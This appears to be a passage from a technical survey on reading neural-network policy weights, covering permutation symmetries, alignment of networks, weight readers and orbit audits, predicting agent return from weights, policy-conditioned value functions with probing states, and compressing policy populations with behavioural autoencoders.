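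Sorting keeps every value. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, sort the weights within each layer before looking for backdoors, including backdoors in reinforcement-learning policies. But sorting each layer separately still can't distinguish s from −s. An older method, which Uriot and Izzo attribute to Thierens, orders whole units by their biases, so each unit keeps its own weights. However, if two units have biases of 0.50 and 0.51, a tiny change in either can swap their order and move the network a long way in weight space.

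### Aligning networks with each other

Alignment reorders one network's units to match those of another. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give three algorithms for this. One of them compares the weights directly. Let A be the weight vector of a reference network, B that of another network, and P a reordering of B's hidden units. The algorithm looks for the P that maximises the inner product ⟨A, PB⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Reordering doesn't change the length of B, so

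‖A − PB‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, PB⟩

and the same P brings the networks as close together as possible. For the two steering networks, the inner product is −4 before the swap and 4 after it. The distance falls from 4 to 0, and the average of the two networks steers again.

With several hidden layers, the best order for one layer's neurons depends on the order of the next layer's. As *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) explains, the algorithm matches one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the result stops changing, which gives only an approximate answer.

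Ainsworth and colleagues argue that, after such reordering, trained networks often lie in nearly a single basin, where a mixture of two good networks is also good. They demonstrate this with independently trained image classifiers, but also give a counterexample. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), their results came from networks that used a particular kind of normalisation and were 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Later work relaxed the condition on normalisation, but a Cart-Pole policy with 30 hidden units is still much narrower than the networks in those experiments.

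*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier evidence supports only the weak claim that, for any two networks, some reordering connects them. Putting a thousand agents on one map requires a single ordering for each agent that suits all the others at once, and there is only preliminary evidence that this is possible. The reordering that aligns two trained networks also aligns their partly trained versions, which is useful for populations that include snapshots from training.

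Roboticists have tried aligning policy networks, but to merge them rather than map them. *Renaissance Robot* (2022) starts at the first hidden layer, where both policies receive the same kind of input. It pairs units with similar input weights, carries the new order forward to the next layer, and averages the two policies once every layer is matched. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) deals with many policies. It describes a version of Git Re-Basin that repeatedly picks one policy at random and aligns it with the average of the rest. It also describes soft matching, in which a unit may correspond to a blend of several others. This is more flexible than reordering units, but it no longer guarantees that the policy's outputs stay the same.

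One-to-one matching also has to pair units that have no counterpart in the other network, like those Li and colleagues found in image classifiers. Uriot and Izzo, who align units by their activity instead of their weights, add that many units capture only noise.

### Starting from the same weights

Researchers can avoid much of this by starting every network from the same weights, since a unit that begins in the same place often ends up with a similar role. Huster and colleagues found that sorting greatly improved backdoor detection among networks trained from random weights. It made detection slightly worse among networks fine-tuned from a common ancestor, apparently because sorting destroyed useful information in the order of the units.

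*NNiT* (2026) shows how heavily a generator of robot policies can rely on a shared order of hidden units. Its training set came from a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of other networks. Policies from different random seeds had weights of similar size in the same positions, with a correlation of about 0.65, compared with about 0 for separately trained policies. The generated policies succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time on a task called PickCube. When the experimenters shuffled the hidden units of the training policies, which did not change how those policies acted, all 80 of the newly generated policies failed.

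Training all the agents from the same starting weights produces a narrower population. That population may leave out solutions that other starting weights would have led to, so studying it is a poor way to find out how many distinct strategies a task allows. A map of it also can't reliably place an agent that somebody else trained.

### Networks that respect the symmetry

Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes the weight reader, the network that takes them as input. For a policy with one hidden layer, the reader can process each unit separately and add up the results:

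z = ρ(Σⱼ φ(wⱼ, bⱼ, vⱼ))

Here wⱼ, bⱼ and vⱼ are the input weights, bias and output weights of unit j, and the reader learns the functions φ and ρ. The order of the units doesn't affect the sum, so it doesn't affect z. The function φ also takes each unit's weights together. For example, if φ multiplies w by v, the sum is 2 for the network that computes s and −2 for the one that computes −s, even though the two have the same layer-by-layer statistics.

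In a deeper network, one unit's output weight is another unit's input weight, so treating each unit separately is not enough. Navon and colleagues (2023) and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) both published designs for this case. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, the paper by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, describes layers that share parameters so that reordering the input network's units reorders the layer's output in the same way and changes nothing else. A final pooling step then makes the result independent of the order. Graph-based readers, such as the one Kofinas and colleagues published in 2024, treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as the links between them. Yeom and Lee (2025) note in *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* that these readers can also process networks with different architectures, which a fixed list of weights does not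 allow.

Zhou and colleagues name policy evaluation as a possible use, but they tested their design on image classifiers and on networks that store images. Work on policies has often avoided the weights. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) and *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) describe a policy by its outputs on a set of probing states, which reordering or rescaling does not affect.

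### Orbit audits

A reader can handle one symmetry correctly and still be misled by another. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (first released as *Consistency is not understanding*). They used neural fields, small networks that each store one picture by computing the brightness or colour at any point in it. The readers had to name the picture's subject from the weights. The researchers then replaced each field with another from its orbit, the set of weight vectors that reordering, rescaling and similar changes can reach without altering the picture.

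The table gives percentage accuracy for fields with ReLU units, before and after a random reordering and rescaling. Guessing would score about 17 per cent on the six shapes and 10 per cent on the ten digits.

| Reader | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Digits, before | Digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 96.7 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 11.5 |
| Order-free reader | 96.7 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 20.0 |
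| Order-free, trained on transformed copies too | 100.0 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 55.5 |
| Order-free, with scales normalised | 95.0 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Full list of weights, normalised and sorted | 71.7 | 71.7 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Field's outputs at 81 points | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

The order-free reader follows the formula above. Reordering alone did not affect its accuracy on shapes, but rescaling alone cut it to 26.7 per cent. The reader evidently relied on the typical sizes of trained weights, which the picture does not determine. The scaling factors ranged from 1/16 to 16, and training would rarely produce such lopsided networks, so the reader might still do well on ordinary ones.

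Cha and colleagues solved the problem by normalising the scales. They divided each unit's input weights and bias by their joint length and multiplied its output weight by the same number, which made all rescaled versions of a unit identical. Training the reader on transformed copies helped less, and on digits its output still changed for 38 per cent of the fields.

Fields with sine units have other symmetries, such as shifting a unit's bias by a whole period. On colour photographs, this shift cut a graph-based reader's accuracy from 25.2 to 12.9 per cent, although reordering the units changed none of its answers. A reader's answers can also change while its accuracy stays almost the same. Sign flips changed 10.5 per cent of the answers of HiddenProbe, a reader that uses the activity of hidden units, while its accuracy rose from 57.8 to 57.9 per cent.

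Removing the symmetries doesn't make the weights easy to read, either. In another test on digits, one reader received the activity of all the hidden units in a standard order and scale, together with the output weights and bias, and reached 38.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when Cha and colleagues first combined those same numbers into the field's outputs, which takes a single step of multiplication and addition. The first reader had all the information it needed but had not learned to do that step.

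These experiments used pictures, but the same audit would work on a map of agents, because reordering and rescaling preserve a policy's outputs just as exactly. An audit of agents could also change weights, such as those of the silent Cart-Pole unit, that matter only in states the agent doesn't visit. The predicted return should then stay the same, but the verdict on whether the agent has a backdoor may have to change, because the trigger could lie in one of those states.

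## Can weights predict how well an agent will perform?

Among agents trained in the same way, simple statistics of the weights can predict return quite well. Much of that accuracy may come from the size of the weights, which reflects how far training has gone more than what the agent has learned. Researchers who wanted predictions good enough to improve a policy have mostly used the policy's actions in a few chosen states as input, instead of its weights.

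### Statistics of the weights

The method comes from image classification. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small classifiers, 30,000 on each of four sets of pictures, with randomly chosen training settings. All the networks had the same four-layer design with 4,970 weights. The researchers summarised each layer's connection weights by their mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles, and did the same for its biases, which gave 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network. They then trained a standard regression method, based on decision trees, to predict a network's accuracy on new pictures from those numbers.

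They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a network's true accuracy, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average accuracy. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Unlike a correlation, R² drops if every prediction is half the true value. The table gives the range over the four sets of pictures.

| What the predictor received | R² |
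|---|---|
| 56 statistics of the layers | 0.984–0.993 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.970–0.989 |
| 8 numbers for the size of each layer's weights and biases | 0.960–0.983 |
| The training settings | 0.918–0.935 |
| The learning rate only | 0.015–0.035 |

Predictors did better with the statistics than with the full list of weights used to compute them. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that a predictor given the full list would have to learn to sort the weights to find a percentile, and that 56 statistics are easier to learn from than thousands of weights.

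The eight sizes did nearly as well, which makes the result easier to explain. Many of the networks had failed to train and were guessing, so a large part of the variation in performance came from whether training had worked at all. Among the networks that two of the optimisers had trained on greyscale photographs, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to tell. It was below 0.1 in the networks that were close to guessing and above 0.1 in the rest.

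These networks were also too small to overfit, so their accuracy on new pictures hardly differed from their accuracy on the training pictures, and a predictor of one also predicted the other. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor to 216 much larger networks that did overfit, they used Kendall's τ to compare its ranking with the true one. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among the widest networks, τ was 0.50 with training accuracy but only 0.32 with test accuracy. The researchers suspect the predictor was using training accuracy as a shortcut.

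### Predicting scores on unseen levels

Moulin and Elbers applied the recipe to reinforcement learning and asked a harder question, whether an agent's weights can predict how well it will play levels it has never seen. They trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. In the maze game, Minigrid's SimpleCrossing, the agent passes through gaps in walls to reach a goal. In the platform game, CoinRun, it jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Both games generate levels from a seed number, so new levels are easy to make.

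Each Minigrid agent trained for 2 million steps on a single maze and then played 1,000 unseen ones. Moulin and Elbers used a single maze because training on several would have bunched the scores around the average, and they wanted the full range, including agents that score 0. For CoinRun, they trained 3,000 agents for 150,000 steps each on 20 levels and tested them on 500 unseen ones. The label was the average reward on the unseen levels, which lies between 0 and 1 in Minigrid and between 0 and 10 in CoinRun. SimpleCrossing has few possible mazes, so some of the unseen ones may have had a familiar layout. Moulin and Elbers therefore added random noise to the agents' test observations to make sure they were new.

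The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for two networks, the convolutional network and an ordinary network that took the statistics of each layer as input.

| Reader | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, raw weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Statistics of each layer | 0.885 | 0.568 |

The Minigrid correlations are high, but the CoinRun ones are much weaker than they may look. A straight line accounts for a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation, which is 32 per cent for the statistics (correlation 0.568) and 18 per cent for the raw weights (0.423). Moulin and Elbers had decided to treat any correlation above 0.5 as a usable signal, so on CoinRun only the statistics passed. But the plots show about 150 agents for one reader and 100 for the other. With samples of that size, the gap between the two correlations is only about one and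 a half standard errors and could easily be chance.

### Generalisation or training progress?

The label in these experiments is an agent's score on unseen levels, not the drop in its score from familiar to unseen levels. An agent that plays well everywhere gets a high label, and one that has learned nothing gets a low label. A model that reads the weights can therefore predict the label well by detecting general skill, without detecting anything specific to generalisation.

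A reader can achieve a high correlation just by separating the agents that learned the game from those that didn't. Suppose half the agents in a population never learned and score 0 on unseen mazes, while the other half have scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. A reader that predicted 0 for every agent in the first half and 0.6 for every agent in the second would have a correlation of 0.96 with the true scores, but its predictions would not help anyone choose between two agents that had both learned to play.

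The way to separate generalisation from skill is to compare agents that do equally well in training. If P is the predicted score, G the actual score on unseen levels and T the return on the training levels, the partial correlation does this:

r(P, G | T) = (r_PG − r_PT · r_GT) / √((1 − r_PT²)(1 − r_GT²))

The CoinRun result is r_PG = 0.568. If training return had a correlation of 0.7 with the prediction and 0.8 with the score on unseen levels, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.568 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.008, and the partial correlation would be about 0.02. The prediction would then contain almost no information about generalisation beyond what training return provides. Moulin and Elbers don't report the training returns, so the real partial correlation could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

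The statistics that the researchers kept also suggest that weight size helps predict an agent's score. They started with the same seven statistics for each of the agent's three layers, 21 in all, and dropped those that correlated weakly with the score. Eleven remained for Minigrid and nine for CoinRun, all of them variances, quartiles, minimums or maximums rather than means or medians. These describe how widely a layer's weights spread, and if the weights average about zero, their variance is their average squared size. Weights usually start small and move as the agent learns, so agents that have learned more may well have wider spreads. All the agents in each game trained for the same number of steps, but they may not have made the same progress. The convolutional reader could have used size too, since a small patch of the picture is enough to show whether the weights in it are large.

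Moulin and Elbers could have tested this explanation by giving a reader only the size of each layer, as Unterthiner and colleagues did. They could also have shuffled the weights within each layer of a good agent. Shuffling would almost certainly ruin the agent's performance without changing the reader's predicted score, so the reader's predictions can only be accurate for networks produced by training.

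Which agents Moulin and Elbers used to choose the features matters less. They calculated the correlations between the statistics and the scores, set a cut-off near 0.3 and adjusted it by trying different values. They don't say whether they excluded the test agents from this step. If they included them, the reported correlations are a little too high, but with 3,000 agents, a statistic unrelated to the scores would have a correlation of about 0.02 by chance and would rarely get near the cut-off.

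Agents that trained on the same maze are a bigger worry. Eilertsen and colleagues found that the weights of image classifiers contain clear traces of their training data. If one agent from a maze is in the training set and another is in the test set, a predictor could identify the maze from the weights and output the score that usually goes with it. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this kind of leak by training only one network for each combination of settings. Moulin and Elbers don't mention splitting their agents by maze.

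### Adding the predictor to the training loss

Moulin and Elbers then used the statistics reader to train better agents. PPO works by reducing a loss, and they added a term to it:

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) − c₃G(θ)

G(θ) is the generalisation score that the reader predicts from the current weights, and c₃ = 0.5 sets how much it counts in the combined loss. The paper's formula has a plus sign before G, but its algorithm uses −G, which rewards a high prediction. At each update, the algorithm computes the statistics of the policy's weights, passes them to the reader and adjusts the policy to lower the combined loss. The reader stays frozen because training could otherwise reduce the loss by making the reader predict higher scores.

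They trained 30 agents with the new loss and 30 with ordinary PPO in each game for a million steps, and tested them every 50,000 steps on 1,000 new levels. In both games, the agents trained with the new loss had a higher average score throughout training. They present this as curves with standard errors and give no final scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The 20 tests in each run follow the same agents, so they are not independent evidence. They chose c₃ by trying values between 0 and 2 and keeping the one that improved generalisation most. If they used the same test levels for that choice, the comparison slightly favours the new loss.

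Supposing the gain is real, the reader's grasp of generalisation may not be what produced it. The new term can act on the policy only through a handful of statistics. For the variance of a layer with n weights, the gradient with respect to one weight is

∂Var/∂wᵢ = 2(wᵢ − w̄)/n

where w̄ is the layer's average weight. Depending on whether the reader associates a high variance with good or bad scores, the term pushes all the weights in the layer away from their average or pulls them towards it. Pulling them in is very close to weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that shrinks all weights towards zero. A comparison with carefully tuned weight decay would show whether the reader contributes anything more, but the study compares the new loss only with ordinary PPO.

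The CoinRun reader was also trained on agents with 150,000 steps of training, while the new agents trained for a million, so most of each run fell outside the range of its training data.

Moulin and Elbers say their method greatly reduces the computation needed to assess an agent. That holds for each additional agent, but they first had to train 3,000 CoinRun agents and play 1.5 million test levels to label them. For someone with a few dozen agents to assess, running them takes far less computation.

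### Value functions that take a policy as input

A separate line of research also predicts return from a policy, but does so to improve the policy directly. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward one policy will collect from each state, so it goes out of date whenever that policy changes. A policy-conditioned value function V(θ) takes the policy as input and estimates the return of a whole episode. In principle, a single such function could cover every policy with a given architecture, including those that have never been run.

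Such a function must exist, because the weights and the environment together determine the expected return. For an environment with a finite number of states, *Policy Evaluation Networks* gives it exactly:

J(θ) = d₀ᵀ(I − γP_θ)⁻¹r_θ

Here d₀ holds the probability of starting in each state, P_θ the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, and r_θ the expected reward in each state under the policy. γ sets how much future rewards count. P_θ and r_θ depend on both the environment and the weights. V(θ) is not given the environment's rules, so it has to learn them from examples, and what it learns holds only for the environment those examples came from.

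The examples are pairs of a policy and the return r that it collected. Training adjusts V to reduce the average of (V(θ) − r)². Once V is accurate, one can improve a policy without running it, by repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that raises the prediction:

θ ← θ + η∇V(θ)

where η is the size of each change.

The simplest version feeds V the raw list of weights. Faccio (2024) reports in *Reinforcement Learning with General Evaluators and Generators of Policies* that this works for shallow policies. One test used Swimmer, a simulated worm that moves forward by bending its joints. After V had learned from 100,000 steps of play, Faccio froze it and trained five new policies using only its gradient. They reached an average return of 297, while the best policy V had learned from scored 225. Results were much worse for policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, and new policies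 matched the main one only in simple environments or early in training.

*Policy Evaluation Networks* attributes the problem to the hidden layer. Its Cart-Pole experiment ran 1,000 random policies for 100 episodes each and discarded every policy that averaged more than 30 steps out of 100. It trained a value function on the rest, then used that function's gradient to improve five new random policies. For policies with no hidden layer, a value function that took the raw weights as input worked well, and the new policies reached a return of about 70. This approach failed for policies with a hidden layer of 30 units, the same size as in the networks of Chang and colleagues. A value function that instead took the policies' actions in 20 states as input brought all five new policies to near-optimal play.

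For a policy without a hidden layer, these two kinds of input are equivalent. Its action in a state s is θᵀs, a weighted sum of the observations. Its actions in 20 states are therefore 20 weighted sums of its weights, which is what a first layer of 20 units would compute from the raw weights. A hidden layer breaks this equivalence, because the effect of each weight then depends on the weights in the next layer, and the order of the units becomes arbitrary.

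### Probing states

The states in which a value function tests a policy are called probing states, and the policy's answers form its fingerprint. With K probing states the value function has the form

V(θ) = U(π_θ(s̃₁), …, π_θ(s̃_K))

where π_θ(s̃ₖ) is the policy's response in state s̃ₖ and U is a network that turns all the responses into a predicted return. The researchers don't choose the states. They start them as random noise, and training adjusts them together with U, so that they drift towards inputs where a policy's response says most about its return. In the Cart-Pole experiment, 20 states with two action probabilities each gave a fingerprint of 40 numbers in place of 212 weights.

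Probing uses the weights only to run the network and compute what the policy would do, so its success is not evidence that anyone can judge an agent by inspecting its weights. It still requires no episodes, because a few quick calculations replace thousands of simulator steps.

Because V depends only on a policy's responses, it can also assess policies whose architecture differs from those it was trained on. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) trained a value function on Swimmer policies with two hidden layers, then used it to train a policy with no hidden layers. The new policy reached a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best policy in the value function's training data.

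The main experiments used 200 probing states and policies with about 70,000 weights. The algorithm adds a little noise to the current policy's weights, runs one episode, stores the policy with its return, updates V, and moves the policy along V's gradient. The table gives the mean final return over 20 runs, with standard deviations. Augmented random search (ARS) improves a policy by trying random changes to its weights, while deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns from the reward of every step.

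| Task | V(θ), 200 probing states | ARS | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 349 ± 60 | 342 ± 21 | 129 ± 25 |
| Hopper | 2,969 ± 165 | 2,340 ± 199 | 1,634 ± 1,036 |
| Walker | 2,333 ± 343 | 1,488 ± 961 | 2,432 ± 1,330 |
| Ant | 1,549 ± 240 | 1,697 ± 225 | 466 ± 716 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,067 ± 820 | 2,497 ± 611 | 10,695 ± 1,358 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 7,649 ± 2,640 | 4,515 ± 2,733 | 7,377 ± 3,770 |

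The method was competitive except on the half-cheetah, a running robot. V(θ) learns only from the total return of each episode, without using information about which steps produced it, so it learns slowly where individual steps are informative. Faccio adds that soft actor-critic (SAC), a stronger algorithm than DDPG, needs less experience in many of these tasks.

Far fewer than 200 states were enough in some environments. With five states, the method reached scores of 314 in Swimmer and 2,790 in Hopper, a one-legged robot that moves by jumping. In Walker, which has two legs, the method needed at least 50 states to score above 2,000.

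Faccio and colleagues then tried to copy a policy from its actions in a few probing states. They took three of the states learned for Swimmer, recorded an optimal policy's action in each, and trained a new network on only those three examples. It scored 355, against 364 for the original. In Hopper, a network trained on five examples scored 2,200, against 2,450 for the original.

Three examples barely constrain what the new network does in other states, so the copy depends on how the network happens to generalize from them. The choice of examples also matters. Faccio tried every set of three from the five learned states, and many gave poor copies. The experiment is probably as much evidence about Swimmer as about probing. Faccio and colleagues conclude that some popular test environments require an agent to learn only a few crucial responses.

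The learned probing states can themselves be informative. In one Hopper state, the robot falls almost at once if it does nothing, but a single action from a good policy keeps it up longer. In Ant, a four-legged robot, training pushed 84 of the numbers in every probing state almost to zero. Those numbers should have described contact forces, but a simulator bug had been setting them all to zero.

Faccio acknowledges a weakness in using a fixed set of probing states. Good and bad policies may spend their time in very different states, so the probing states that distinguish two bad policies may be useless for distinguishing two good ones. Faccio proposes choosing each new state based on the policy's outputs for earlier ones, but has not tested this method on reinforcement-learning tasks.

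### Following a predictor too far

A predictor can be accurate on the policies it was trained on but badly wrong about those reached by following its gradient. Faccio and colleagues measured this with classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained a value function only on networks with an accuracy of at most 12 per cent, barely better than guessing, and then used its gradient to update a new network. The new network reached about 65 per cent, far above any network in the training data, but the predictions became less accurate after about 80 steps.

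The same thing happened to agents. Faccio regularly saw a policy's return rise sharply and then fall as the policy moved into parts of weight space that the value function had not been trained on. In one Swimmer experiment, the value function learned from a fixed set of records in which the best policy scored 58. New policies that followed its gradient climbed to 237 and then dropped to 167. The new policies were never run in the environment as part of training, so there was no way to tell when to stop.

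*Policy Evaluation Networks* suggests limiting the number of steps and checking regularly that the real return is still rising. Its algorithm tests the policy after every step and keeps the best one. These tests are sensible, but they require running the agent, which loses some of the advantage of predicting performance from weights.

Agents trained with Moulin and Elbers's loss are better protected, because the rest of the PPO loss still trains them to earn real reward. The policy could still raise its predicted score by changing the spread of its weights without generalising any better. Plotting the predicted score against the real one during training would show whether this happens, but the study shows only the real score.

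### Recent attempts on harder tasks

Later work has returned to raw weights with some success. In *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained V(θ) on a version of Ant where the robot must walk at two metres per second. They ran 4,096 simulations in parallel, each with a slightly different policy. With at least 2,048 simulations, the method solved the task and was competitive with PPO and SAC, but with fewer it didn't reach a quarter of the maximum return.

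In this setting, V predicted performance better from raw weights than from 200 learned probing states. Giving V both worked better than the probing states alone but much worse than the raw weights alone. Features from a universal neural functional, a network designed to respect the symmetries of weight space, matched the raw weights only when V also received the raw weights.

The policies in each batch were noisy copies of one current policy, so their hidden units were in the same order and V only had to be accurate in a small neighbourhood of weight space. A population of separately trained agents has neither advantage. This difference explains how raw weights could work here, despite the apparent conflict with the earlier work, but it doesn't explain why the probing states did worse.

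Bohlinger and Peters also had to keep every weight between −0.1 and 0.1, because the weights otherwise kept growing. One would expect this if larger weights raised the predicted return beyond the range where the prediction was reliable.

Other recent work relies on behaviour. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) reuses policies from a library to solve new tasks without further play. It predicts each policy's performance from the situations the policy tends to lead to, then ranks the candidates by those predictions. Ranking requires less of a predictor than following its gradient does, because the candidates already exist and the predictor isn't used to change them.

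In *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) probe each policy with a small set of learned states and give their value function both the policy's actions and the activity of its hidden units in those states. The value function learns from several policies at once while they are all still changing. On each of eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, which are much harder to control than Swimmer, the method's average return matched or beat that of the best competing method.

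Bai and colleagues caution that their system differs from earlier ones in several ways and that they did not test how much each difference contributes. They also cite a 2023 benchmark in which the main earlier versions of policy-conditioned value functions could not compete with a standard algorithm, though that benchmark predates several of the training techniques Bai and colleagues use.

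## Can thousands of weights be reduced to a few coordinates without losing the behaviour?

On simple tasks, a few coordinates are often enough to preserve the best behaviour in a population. Tenedini and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose decoder turns a single number into a network of 121,801 weights. The best networks it produced drove a simulated car up a hill as well as the best ones in the training data. The evidence is much weaker for harder tasks such as Hopper, where the training data contained hardly any competent agents. A follow-up study found that the method failed there.

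### The manifold hypothesis for policies

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, such as a curve or a bent sheet, and its dimension is the number of coordinates it takes to locate a point on it. In the hypothesis of Tenedini and colleagues, the behaviours an agent can produce form a manifold whose dimension is low and depends mainly on the environment. By behaviour they mean how often a policy takes each action in each state, which is its occupancy multiplied by its action probabilities:

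d_π(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a | s)

Suppose an agent crosses a corridor of ten cells and chooses its speed in each one. Ten numbers describe everything it can do, even if its network has a million weights. A longer corridor would require more numbers.

Most control tasks have continuous states, so this kind of counting gives no limit. A large enough network can vary its action separately in any number of small regions of the state space. The hypothesis therefore has to be approximate, with a few coordinates capturing most of the differences between policies. Whether that is true depends on which differences count and how much error is acceptable.

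*Policy Manifold Search for Improving Diversity-based Neuroevolution* (2020) proposed that weight space contains a curved, lower-dimensional surface dense with solutions to a given task. Its successor, *Policy Manifold Search* (2021), learned such a surface from a growing collection of policies and searched along it for new ones. This search found more policies with distinct behaviours than the methods it was compared with.

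Mutti, Del Col and Restelli came closer to the present hypothesis in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that only a limited number of policies matter in a given environment, since many policies interact with it in nearly the same way. But they looked for a finite set of representative policies rather than coordinates for mapping the policy space.

Training also seems to use few dimensions. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) tested two popular algorithms on simulated control tasks and found that the gradients lie in a low-dimensional subspace that changes slowly. This finding applies to one agent's path through weight space. A thousand agents could each follow a low-dimensional path in a different direction, so a whole population may still need many dimensions.

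Autoencoders that try to reproduce the weights have achieved only modest compression. In their Cart-Pole map, Chang and colleagues reduced 212 weights to 32 coordinates, a ratio of less than 7 to 1. In 2023, Hegde, Batra and colleagues compressed a large archive of policies 13-fold using a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from examples. According to Tenedini and colleagues, the highest ratio for this kind of method is 19 to 1.

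### Training an autoencoder on behaviour

Tenedini and colleagues start with untrained networks. They draw the weights at random, which takes little compute, and generate 10,000 to 100,000 networks per population. Their main test is Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. The policy receives the car's position and velocity and outputs a push between −1 and 1.

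Most random networks behave alike, so the next step selects the unusual ones. The distance between two policies is the difference between their actions, added up over about 3,000 states:

D(π, π′) = √( Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − π′(sᵢ)‖² )

A policy's novelty is its average distance to its 15 nearest neighbours. The algorithm keeps the most novel tenth of the networks.

The autoencoder then learns from the selected networks. With f as its encoder and g as its decoder, it rebuilds each weight vector θᵢ as θ̂ᵢ = g(f(θᵢ)). Training minimises a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the actions of the N original policies and their rebuilt versions in M sampled states:

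L = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖π_θᵢ(sⱼ) − π_θ̂ᵢ(sⱼ)‖²

The weights don't appear in this formula. If the decoder returned the small steering network with its two hidden units swapped, the squared error in the weights would be 16, but the behavioural loss would be 0.

This sidesteps the symmetries of weight space, as Tenedini and colleagues say, but only for the decoder, which needs to produce just one of the many equivalent versions of each policy. The encoder still reads the raw weights in their arbitrary order, and its first layer reduces them to 25 weighted sums. The loss rewards an encoder that gives reordered copies of a policy the same code, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

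This stage uses no rewards and runs none of the policies. For the comparison, the researchers take states from a regular grid of positions and velocities in Mountain Car, and draw them at random from a fixed range for the simulated robots. The autoencoder therefore receives no information about how the car or the robot moves. This is awkward for the hypothesis that the environment determines the number of dimensions, because only the range of the environment's states and the number of its actions enter the loss.

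Once the autoencoder is ready, the researchers freeze the decoder, choose a task and look for the code z that gives the best policy. The chain rule offers one way to do this:

∇_z J = (∂g/∂z)ᵀ ∇_θ J

Here J is the expected return, and the formula converts the usual gradient for thousands of weights into a gradient for a few coordinates. The experiments used a simpler method, policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE). It places a bell curve over the latent space, draws a few codes from it, runs the decoded policies, and shifts the curve towards the codes with higher returns. PGPE works poorly with thousands of weights but well in a space of two or three dimensions. In Mountain Car, 50 rounds of four codes each took 200 episodes.

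They tried the latent search on four tasks in Mountain Car and four in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. In seven of the eight, it settled on a solution faster than every standard algorithm they compared it with, though not always on the best solution. It failed on a Mountain Car task that rewards height, because very few of the random networks had done well on that task.

### What performance recovery measures

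To find out how much the compression loses, Tenedini and colleagues decode many points of the latent space, run the resulting policies and calculate

recovery = (u_L − l_D) / (u_D − l_D)

where u_D and l_D are the highest and lowest returns among the policies in the training data, and u_L is the highest return among the decoded policies. They average each of these over three repetitions. A recovery of 1 means that the best decoded policy is as good as the best policy in the data, and 0 means that it is only as good as the worst.

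The table gives the results for Mountain Car when the starting pool contained 50,000 random networks, with standard deviations in brackets. The goal is on the right-hand hill in the standard task and on the left-hand hill in the left task. The other two tasks reward the car at every step, one for its speed and the other for its height.

| Weights | Coordinates | Standard | Left | Speed | Height |
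|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0.64 (0.19) | 0.64 (0.19) | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.11 (0.11) |
| 17 | 2 | 0.93 (0.10) | 0.98 (0.03) | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.45 (0.14) |
| 17 | 3 | 0.94 (0.06) | 0.99 (0.02) | 0.44 (0.20) | 0.47 (0.28) |
| 1,185 | 1 | 0.66 (0.21) | 0.78 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.04) | 0.15 (0.04) |
| 1,185 | 2 | 1.01 (0.01) | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.45 (0.03) |
| 1,185 | 3 | 1.02 (0.00) | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.04) |
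| 121,801 | 1 | 1.02 (0.00) | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.47 (0.03) |
| 121,801 | 2 | 1.01 (0.00) | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.05) | 0.55 (0.11) |
| 121,801 | 3 | 1.01 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.01) | 0.57 (0.13) |

The highest compression, 121,801 to 1, is in the seventh row. One coordinate was enough to recover the best policy for reaching either hill, but it lost about a third of the range of returns for speed and half the range for height.

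Larger networks were generally easier to compress, which fits the idea that extra weights add redundancy rather than dimensions. But network size still affects behaviour. In the height task, the best random networks with 121,801 weights scored higher than the best with 17, and the maps of larger networks had more complicated patterns of return.

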